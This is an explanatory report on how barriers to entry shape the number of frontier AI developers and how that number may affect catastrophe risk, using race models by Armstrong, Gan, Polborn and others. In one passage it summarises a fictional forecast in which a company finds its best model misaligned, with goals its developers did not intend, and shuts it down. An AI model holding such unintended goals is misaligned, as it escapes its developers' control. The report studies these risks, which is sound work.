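# Barriers to Entry and the Number of Frontier AI Developers: Effects on Safety

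## What counts as a frontier developer, and what keeps others out

A frontier developer, or "lab", is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability then available. In late 2026 there are between two and a dozen, depending on the definition. Most are American and several are Chinese. Economists explain such small numbers by barriers to entry, meaning anything that makes it costly or impossible for a new firm to compete with existing ones. People who work on AI safety care about the number because the risk of a catastrophe may depend on how many organisations build the most capable systems and how hard they compete.

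Judging how many companies should build the most capable AI for the sake of safety, and whether the market produces more or fewer than that, requires first counting the companies that do so now. Published counts disagree.

### Four ways of counting

Commentators give the lowest counts. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, called the frontier a "two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also counted two but described OpenAI as the company in trouble. Four more careful measures give higher counts.

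| Yardstick | Test | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Most computing power in use, end of 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI (5) | Chinese labs (no estimates yet); cloud companies that only rent out chips |
| Model ranking | Above 50 on a composite index, 28 October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (3) | Meta, SpaceXAI, all Chinese labs |
| California's SB 53 | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Roughly 5 to 8, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | Anyone who trains below the threshold, however good the model |
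| Capability in any country | Models competitive with the world's best | The five American labs plus DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot (9) | Mistral; firms that build on other companies' models |

The five in the top row come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates by a research institute that tracks trends in AI. SpaceXAI (the former xAI) is fifth, with about a third of OpenAI's capacity. The estimates cover the computing power a lab uses, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, while Google rents out a large part of what it owns or uses it for other purposes. Chinese labs are absent because the research is unfinished, and Epoch AI began with the American companies because it knows them better. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a developer as frontier if it has the most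 computing power or is globally competitive with less, and gives the leading Chinese labs as an example of the latter.

Rankings move much faster than computing capacity. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Until June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on it. By 17 July SpaceXAI, Meta and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, had joined them, but Google had not (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a revised index with harder tests. Anthropic and OpenAI then held the top five places, while Google's best model scored 50 and Moonshot's 46. The next day a new Google model, open only to selected users, took first place with 59. The number of labs above 50 was therefore two in early June, six in July and three at the end of October,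 and part of the last change came from the new tests.

Which developers count as frontier also depends on the test. On Arena, where users vote between models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, Google held the top three places in the week of 16 to 22 November. Meta came fourth, Anthropic seventh, and the best Chinese model, from Moonshot, 22nd. IT之家, which reported these rankings in its weekly summary *AI大模型周榜* (2026), warns that votes measure taste, not ability. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a test of knowledge work, Moonshot is level with the leaders. Its model and those from Anthropic and Meta are within ten points of one another, with error margins of about 26 points each. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance.

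California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines frontier developers by how much compute they use in training, not by how they rank against other developers. Under the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a "frontier model" is any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (FLOP), including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The definition doesn't consider nationality or model quality, so a lab that uses compute inefficiently can qualify with a mediocre model while a more efficient lab with an excellent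 model does not.

It is uncertain how many companies meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at five to eight, but also holds that no current model reaches the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. These claims conflict, and the second cannot be right in 2026. Nvidia's H100, the chip in which Epoch measures capacity, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025, equal to some 615,000 H100s, would pass 10^26 operations in about six days at 30 per cent of its peak speed. Outsiders cannot settle the number because companies disclose too little. A legal note on JD Supra observes that few companies have said publicly that they are over the threshold, and cites a projection of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.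 A fixed threshold covers more models each year as the frontier moves further beyond it, so the Department must reconsider the definitions annually, starting by 1 January 2027.

The widest of the four counts includes developers regardless of country or budget. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, covers eight developers in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025): the five American companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Adding Moonshot, which Artificial Analysis ranked fifth among all labs in September 2026, ahead of Z.ai and Google, makes nine. Whether all nine are "near" the frontier is a matter of judgment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found four American companies within 25 Arena points of one another in March 2026. DeepSeek, which the report also placed in the top tier, was 79 points behind the leader. Mistral,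 the French company whose latest model Artificial Analysis (2026) rates the most intelligent from outside the United States and China, appears on none of these lists.

Longer lists use other criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published a policy for handling severe risks. They include Naver, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia, but no Chinese lab. A company can publish such a policy without having trained a model that poses those risks.

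Only Anthropic and OpenAI count as frontier developers by every measure at every date in 2026. Google DeepMind has the chips, and its models led two of the rankings in the autumn, but it was not among the July six. A regulator who listed the frontier developers by name in a rule that month would have left out the company that ranked first on the same index in October.

### Training a model and holding one

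All four yardsticks count organisations that train frontier models, but many more hold or use them. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it. When a developer releases the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The software developer Simon Willison described a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, one of the largest with open weights at the time, running on two desktop Macs in November 2025, though Moonshot had needed a data centre to train it.

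A firm can adapt another company's model by training it a little further, for example on legal documents, at a small fraction of the original cost. SB 53 does not count such a firm as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. Other firms use models without changing their weights. GitHub sells a near-frontier coding tool, Copilot Fusion, without a frontier training run of its own. The tool passes work to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it two points below one of the strongest coding agents at half the cost per task.

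The distinction between training a frontier model and having one affects what a regulator can control. Limiting how many companies train frontier models does not limit how many have them once the weights are public or stolen. Similarly, a firm that adapts an open model does not thereby enter the competition to build the next frontier model.

### Fixed costs, sunk costs and two definitions of a barrier

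A fixed cost, such as the cost of training a model, does not depend on how much a firm sells. If a training run costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million paying customers needs $10 from each to cover it, while a company with 10 million needs $100. The larger company therefore has an advantage, which economists call an economy of scale, even if the two models are equally good.

*Barriers to Entry* (Carlton, 2005) defines a sunk cost as one that, like a fixed cost, does not depend on sales, but that a firm cannot recover by shutting down. Frontier AI involves both. Developers can recover part of what they spend on chips. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its data centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. But developers cannot recover the money spent on a training run if nobody wants the model.

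Economists have long disagreed about whether such costs are "barriers". Joe Bain, who wrote the first thorough study of the subject in 1956, defined a barrier as "an advantage of established sellers in an industry over potential entrant sellers". He measured it by how far established firms can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. Economies of scale and large capital needs were associated with high profits in his data, so he counted both as barriers. George Stigler argued in 1968 that a barrier is a cost that newcomers must bear and established firms do not. By his definition, a billion-dollar training bill is not a barrier if newcomers can buy the same chips at the same price, since the incumbents paid it too.

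The disagreement over how to define a barrier to entry has affected rulings in American courts, as McAfee and Mialon (2004) show in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*. In 1984 an appeals court treated the need for large capital outlays as an important barrier in a case against AT&T. In 1986 another appeals court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

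Carlton repeats an example of Stigler's in which a government allows exactly 100 firms into an industry and sells the licences on an open market. Every firm pays the market price, so there is no barrier to entry under Stigler's definition, even though a 101st firm cannot operate. Carlton thinks that saying there is no barrier here badly misuses the English language. A regulator could cap the number of frontier developers in the same way by selling, say, five licences. But a rule that put new models through a costly test and exempted those already on sale would be a barrier even under Stigler's definition.

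Bain's broader sense fits the safety question better, because safety depends on how many developers there are and when they arrive, whether or not the competition between old and new firms is fair. Sunk costs mainly affect the timing. Suppose entry costs 10, all of it sunk, and the market will turn out to be worth either 30 or nothing, with equal probability. Entering now has an expected value of 5 (half of 30, less 10). Waiting a year to find out, and entering only if the market is valuable, has an expected value of 7.5 even if the delay cuts the payoff to 25, because the firm gains 15 half the time and otherwise loses nothing. So the firm waits, even though entering today would be profitable on average. McAfee and Mialon call a cost that harms the public by delaying entry an "antitrust" barrier, and reserve "economic" barrier for Stigler's kind. Carlton goes further, arguing that the long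 run, in which entry has eliminated all excess profit, may be too distant to matter in practice. That point has some force in an industry where the order of the leading labs changes within weeks.

He also warns against inferring too much from the number of firms. When entry has a fixed cost, fewer firms can survive under intense price competition than under a cartel, because each earns less to cover that cost. A market with three developers may therefore be more competitive than one with nine.

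### Entry blockaded, deterred or accommodated

Bain also distinguished three situations an incumbent can face. In a lecture, the MIT economist Glenn Ellison presents them as a game in stages. The incumbent makes an irreversible investment, a newcomer sees it and decides whether to pay the cost of entry, and then whoever is in the market competes.

A hypothetical example shows how the cases differ. Suppose entry costs 10, and the incumbent first invests as much as it would if it had no rivals. If a newcomer would then expect to earn 8, entry is blockaded, meaning that costs alone keep the newcomer out and the incumbent can ignore it.

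If the newcomer expects to earn 14, it will enter unless the incumbent acts. The incumbent might spend extra on cutting its own costs, until the newcomer's expected earnings fall to 10 and entry no longer pays. Suppose the incumbent makes 50 with no threat of entry, 40 after the extra spending, and 30 if it shares the market. It will then spend the money and deter entry. But if keeping the newcomer out would leave it with only 25, it will accept entry and choose the investment that earns it the most against a rival. Where an investment would also help rivals, as advertising for a whole type of product does, the incumbent deters entry by spending less.

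In both blockaded and deterred entry, nobody enters, so they look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. If costs alone keep others out, a government that wants more developers has to lower those costs, for instance by paying for computing power, and policing the incumbents' conduct won't help. If the incumbents are deterring entry, competition law may be enough. The evidence from the summer of 2026 doesn't show which case applies to AI. The four labs that passed 50 on the Intelligence Index that June and July were all existing developers catching up with the leaders, so their progress is weak evidence about whether a new firm could start.

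### How the number could affect safety

Each frontier developer is a separate place where an accident, a theft or a bad decision can happen, and each would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. More developers may also mean a stronger race, in which finishing earlier raises a developer's chance of winning a prize and spending months on safety tests lowers it.

The number of frontier developers also affects whether they can agree to slow down or keep to a common standard. Three companies have fewer interests to reconcile than nine, and fewer rivals to watch for cheating. But a small group can also use an agreement to protect itself from competitors. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up.

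Concentration of power is itself a danger if AI becomes as capable as its developers expect, because each company controls more when there are fewer of them. It could also happen without any agreement among the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warned that a crash like those of the railroad era could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

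## The case that fewer developers are safer

The simplest reason to want fewer frontier developers is that each one adds to the total risk of a catastrophe. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing one, five developers together carry a risk of 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98^5) and ten carry 18.3 per cent. This argument does not rely on a theory of how companies compete.

The arithmetic overstates the risk from having more developers if they tend to fail together. Labs train similar models with similar methods, so all their systems may share a flaw that none of them has noticed. In the extreme case, where either every developer fails or none does, the risk is 2 per cent whether there are five or ten. If half of each developer's 2 per cent risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total risk is 5.9 per cent for five developers and 10.5 per cent for ten. The total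 also depends on whether a newcomer adds risky work or takes it over from others. Ten developers that each carry a 1 per cent risk, because each does half as much risky work, are about as dangerous together as five that each carry a 2 per cent risk.

Labs also decide separately whether a new model is safe to release, so the most optimistic lab could release a dangerous model however careful the others are. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing such a model, and one release is enough to do the harm, the chance of harm rises from 14 per cent with three labs to 37 per cent with nine.

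The number of pairs of labs that have to trust or check each other under an agreement also grows quickly, from three with three labs to 36 with nine. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI had been working on safety with its two main competitors for several weeks. But larger groups can also reach agreements. In the same month, those three companies joined Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, and Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it has no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI.

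The argument so far treats each developer's 2 per cent as fixed. Economists and philosophers who have modelled the AI race argue that this figure rises with the number of rivals, because competition gives each developer a reason to take more risk.

### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gave an early formal version of that argument. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

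A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters in the race. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the winner and a team gains little by cutting safety, but when μ is small, a less capable team can make up the difference by cutting safety.

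Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. They are then all in the same position and choose the same s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings a benefit of εse/μ. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster, but the team bears this only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the benefit equals the cost:

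se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), or complete safety if this is more than 1, where n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of capability relative to safety, and e is the enmity between teams. The number of teams affects only what a team loses by taking fewer precautions. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, and its own precautions then make no difference, so it gives them up more readily. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80 per cent.

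If each team knows its own capability x but not the others', it chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and it only has to move fast enough that challenging it isn't worth the danger for the second team. Its safety level is then Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This lead shrinks as the number of teams grows. It averages μ/(n + 1), which is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five.

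With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the danger whatever the teams know. When μ is 6, it lowers the danger if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks and the best of five teams is seldom weak. But at this level of enmity, the extra teams help only in races that are already fairly safe. Five teams become safer than two only once μ passes about 3.8, and by then the chance of disaster has fallen to about 5 per cent for both.

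The real industry is probably closest to the bottom row. Every lab can see roughly where the others stand from public benchmarks and user rankings, although each knows more about its own unreleased models. In that row, more teams always mean more danger. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to change the number of teams is to encourage mergers. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

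*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also links crowding to short leads. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, one company dominates the American race and, in one of two endings, shuts down its best model after learning that the model is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. In the newer scenario, the same company has two rivals only one month behind, so it can't stop for two months without losing first place. The story illustrates why a company with a longer lead could stop, but it isn't evidence that a real one would.

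In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner builds anything, so the losers' conduct has no effect on the outcome. The extra danger comes entirely from how the teams behave, and the risk calculated at the start of this section would add to it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extended the model for two competing states and allowed the loser to cause a disaster too. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of the risk grows.

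### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above the human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of being first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in what the authors call doom.

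Suppose the industry has a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and engineers. If more firms share the pool, each puts a larger fraction of its part into speed. In an invented example, two firms with 50 units each might put 30 per cent into speed, which leaves 70 units for safety. Five firms with 20 units each might put 60 per cent into speed, which leaves 40. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

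The paper also identifies a critical market size, above which competition makes doom so likely that a firm can no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI. It can expect to lose, yet it keeps racing. For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while doom is worth −100 to every firm, whoever causes it. If the probability of doom is 60 per cent, building AGI is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival builds it instead, the firm gets −60, because it bears the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. A firm that expects its rivals to carry on will therefore carry on too.

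This may explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to develop AI faster. In September 2026, Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* described the same pattern. The heads of rival companies were calling for restraint, but their competing incentives made a slowdown doubtful. According to UChicago Harris, the researchers think that a company can sincerely want industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because it would no longer have to sacrifice safety to keep up. They also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down in response.

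The critical size also determines how risk changes when every firm gets more resources. AGI always arrives sooner, but in a market with few firms the risk of doom can still fall. Each firm expects to gain from AGI and so has a prize to protect, and a larger budget lets it pay for more safety as well as more speed. In a crowded market the risk rises. Firms there expect to lose from AGI but would lose more if a rival got it, so they probably spend the extra money mainly on keeping pace with rivals who also have more.

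A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford safety as well as progress. This is about as far as the case for fewer developers goes, since the government would both restrict the number of companies and help the ones it chose. The proposal depends on knowing whether the industry counts as crowded or concentrated. That depends on how bad the companies think a catastrophe would be and how much safety their money can buy, which are both matters of judgment. The paper claims only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

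### How much harder each extra lab makes the others race

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the argument. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, which makes AI more powerful. A higher share shortens the period, leaving less time to learn how to make AI safe. In most of the cases Gan considers, this raises the hazard, or the risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.

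Four quantities determine how hard the labs race:

- r is the discount rate, the fraction of value a lab loses by waiting a month.
- P is the prize, which goes to whichever lab ends up as the commercial leader.
- B is each firm's other stake, the value it has whether or not it wins the prize.
- k is decisiveness, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k (here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and not enmity).

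Gan sets k at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other then wins the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

If a lab that is level with its rivals takes one more month, it loses r to discounting. The delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize, which is 1/N when all labs are level, by k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), or k(N − 1)/N². Multiplying that reduction by P gives the expected loss. The lab's whole stake is worth B + P/N on average, so this loss is k(N − 1)P/(N(P + NB)) as a fraction of the stake.

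Against these costs, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Let V be the reduction in hazard if every lab took an extra month. Gan assumes that each lab accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a single lab reduces it by only V/N. The lab will wait if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together:

V/N ≥ r + k(N − 1)P/(N(P + NB))

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition in Gan's form:

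V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)P/(P + NB)

He calls the right-hand side the hurdle, meaning the safety benefit that a month's delay across the industry must bring before a racing lab will accept its own part in the delay. If one decision-maker ran all the labs, the hurdle would be just r. The increase from r to Nr reflects the hazard externality, which is the part of the risk a lab creates that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. The remaining term reflects business stealing, in which a lab that pulls ahead improves its own chance of the prize at its rivals' expense, without raising the labs' combined chance.

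Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month and P at three times B, so P/(P + NB) becomes 3/(3 + N). Writing k as 7.5 per cent, the hurdles are:

- for two labs, 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0 per cent a month
- for three labs, 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3 per cent
- for four labs, 4 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6 per cent

Business stealing accounts for nearly all of the increase. Between two labs and three, the hurdle rises by about 3.25 points, of which the hazard externality contributes 0.25. A higher hurdle leads each lab to put more into research:

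| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The row for one lab uses Gan's figures for an industry that acts as one, because the formula reduces to r when N is 1. With four labs, everything except the 5 per cent reserved for safety in the model already goes to capability research. The labs can't go any faster, so adding a fifth leaves the probability at 81 per cent.

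Going from one lab to two adds 47 points of risk, from two to three adds 22, and from three to four adds only 6. Taken at face value, these numbers imply that a single developer is safer than a small group. Anyone who uses them to argue for stopping at three has to point to some other benefit that justifies the second and third labs.

The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three companies are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgment. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and set k at the value that makes three labs do so. The three-lab row is therefore the starting point of the calculation, not a finding about three real companies. The rows for two and four labs are results, but they hold only if the three-lab row is accurate. Gan calls the exercise illustrative. When he starts from a 25 per cent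 probability of catastrophe instead, the three-lab hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of k makes three labs choose the assumed speed.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Gan proves that the hurdle rises with every added lab for any positive r, k, P and B, as long as each lab carries 1/N of the industry's hazard. That condition is odd because it makes a lab in an industry of ten only a tenth as dangerous as a lone lab working at the same speed. Gan adopts it to separate the effect of competition from the effect of having more labs.

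He also tries the alternative of fixing each developer's hazard at a given speed at its three-lab level. A lab then ignores the same fraction of its own hazard however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes 3r + 3k(1 − 1/N)P/(P + NB). With Gan's values, the hurdle is 7.5 per cent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each lab races less hard as others join, because the prize becomes a smaller share of what the industry has at stake.

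Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five. Each lab faces the same hurdle here whether there are two labs or five, so it works at the same speed, and five labs create two and a half times the hazard of two. The whole increase comes from having more labs where a catastrophe can start. If this version is closer to the truth, competition adds nothing to the case against a fourth and fifth developer, which then rests on the simple arithmetic of adding labs and is weak where labs share flaws.

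### What the models take for granted

All three models assume that safety work slows labs down. Many people in the industry agree, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported insiders' view that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The assumption must often hold for a single decision, since a lab that spends three months testing a finished model releases it three months later. It is less clear that it holds for a whole budget, because in Gan's model extra computing power for safety can come out of what the labs use to serve customers. When he raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs race faster, but the probability of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 per cent. Customers may also pay more for a model they can rely on, which would cover the cost of some safety work.

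*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence of how people behave when they must trade safety against speed. It analyses the choices of 338 people who raced against each other in pairs. In each round, a player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also earned more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

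The researchers had expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. In analyses they had not planned in advance, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to make players less careful, though the statistical support is weaker and depends on whether the analysis accounts for a player's first move. These results fit the idea that competition makes people reckless, but they don't show that more competitors make them more reckless, because every race had exactly two players. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, while a catastrophe from AI would fall on everyone.

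The models also assume that the prize goes to whoever is early. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead vary how decisive a lead is, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also qualify the earlier finding that knowing rivals' capabilities is harmful. States that learn they are close together cut safety drastically, but states that learn they are far apart compete less. In their model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. Gan's figures are also sensitive to how much early arrival counts. Halving that parameter, k, reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of three labs. With k halved, three racing labs have a 49 per cent probability of catastrophe, slightly less than two labs have at the original value.

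It is hard to say how decisive the real race will be. First place on the Intelligence Index changed hands often in 2026, which suggests that leads have been short so far. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, disputes the prediction that a handful of companies will monopolise the market. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing suppose, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

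People who expect a decisive race can reply that today's leads come too early to show whether a later one could be decisive. RAND, a policy research organisation, has studied when a lead in AGI would become a "decisive economic advantage". This would happen if better AI led to wider use, which brought in more money to reinvest, and the gap kept growing until no competitor could close it. The monthly rankings of 2026 don't rule this out for later systems. The argument for fewer developers is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly, and much weaker for those who expect an ordinary market in which customers can switch developers.

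Finally, the models hold different things fixed as the number of developers changes. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms share the same resources, much as when a company is broken up. In Gan's, each new lab brings its own computing power, so the industry grows, much as when a rich newcomer enters. Neither model quite describes a lab that closes and leaves its chips and engineers to its rivals.

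A newcomer may also shrink the prize, for instance by starting a price war, and this can reverse Gan's result. If the arrival of a fourth lab cuts P from three times B to less than about 1.9 times B, the hurdle for four labs falls below the original 8.3 per cent for three, and each lab races less hard. Removing a lab may enlarge the prize for the rest, but this effect is more limited, because with two labs the hurdle can't exceed 2r + k, or 8.0 per cent, however large the prize becomes. So within the model, going from three labs to two always slows the race, while going from three to four speeds it up only if the prize keeps enough of its value. Other models differ even on the direction of the effect. In Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having two competitors at all, and further players make everyone less reckless.

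## The case that several developers are safer than one or two

A race between two developers can be more dangerous than a race among five. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches this result with a model in which the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone.

### When the least careful player sets the risk

Each of N players develops its own version of the same risky technology and chooses how loosely to restrict it. For AI, looseness (x) represents how much a system may do on its own. If x exceeds some unknown threshold, the technology causes a catastrophe that destroys every player. The threshold is the same for all players, so the probability of catastrophe depends only on the highest x that any of them chooses.

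If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of every player's x^α, where x is the player's looseness and α is the decisiveness of the contest. A player twice as loose as its only rival wins two times in three when α is 1 and eight times in nine when α is 3.

A player gets v for winning, 0 for losing and −1 in a catastrophe, so v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If a player were sure to win unless there was a catastrophe, it would accept up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe with v = 0.5, and up to a three-in-four chance with v = 3.

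A player who is more careful than the least careful one lowers their own chance of winning without reducing the risk. All players therefore end up equally careless, even those who place little value on winning, and how careless they are depends only on the player with the highest v.

Suppose that all players are level and this most eager one loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and winning is worth v. But the chance of surviving falls by some percentage, ε, and a catastrophe costs the player 1 plus the v/N that it could otherwise expect to win. It holds back if

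ε(1 + v/N) ≥ αv(N − 1)/N², or ε ≥ αv(N − 1)/(N(N + v))

The right-hand side of the second form is the pressure toward recklessness. When α = 1, it equals v(N − 1)/(N(N + v)). For two players with v = 0.5, that is 0.5 × 1/(2 × 2.5) = 0.100. The percentages in the table are the probabilities of catastrophe if risk rises in proportion to looseness, as in Polborn's numerical example.

| Players | Pressure, v = 0.5 | Catastrophe | Pressure, v = 3 | Catastrophe |
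|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 9.1% | 0.300 | 23.1% |
| 3 | 0.095 | 8.7% | 0.333 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 0.073 | 6.8% | 0.300 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.043 | 4.1% | 0.208 | 17.2% |

A lone developer gets the prize however careful it is, so it takes no risk. Once there are rivals, adding more has two opposing effects. A small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many developers than a contest between two, which weakens the reason to be reckless. But each developer in a larger group expects to win less, and so has less to lose in a catastrophe. This second effect is weak when the value of the prize, v, is small, because most of the loss then comes from being destroyed, which is equally bad however many rivals there are. The effect grows with v because the lost prize becomes a larger part of the loss.

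Adding a player to a group of N raises the pressure only if v exceeds N² − N − 1. The worst number of players is therefore two if v is 1 or less, three if v is between 1 and 5, and four if it is between 5 and 11. Polborn considers values above 1 implausible, since a player with v = 1 would stake its survival on a coin toss to win the prize. That is persuasive if the catastrophe is human extinction, but he also applies the model to lesser disasters, such as the sudden loss of most jobs. A company that stood to lose only its own business in such a disaster could easily have a v above 1.

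The calculation also assumes that the third player is no more eager to win than the most eager existing player, and a small difference can cancel the benefit of adding one. If two developers have v = 0.5, any newcomer with v above about 0.53 cancels the gain, and one with v = 1 raises the pressure from 0.100 to 0.167. More entrants make it more likely that one of them is unusually reckless, and the model leaves this out when it compares group sizes.

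It is also always a stable outcome for every player to be as loose as possible, because no player can make the world safer by being careful alone. The results in the table apply if the players settle on the safest stable outcome, as they would if they moved in turn.

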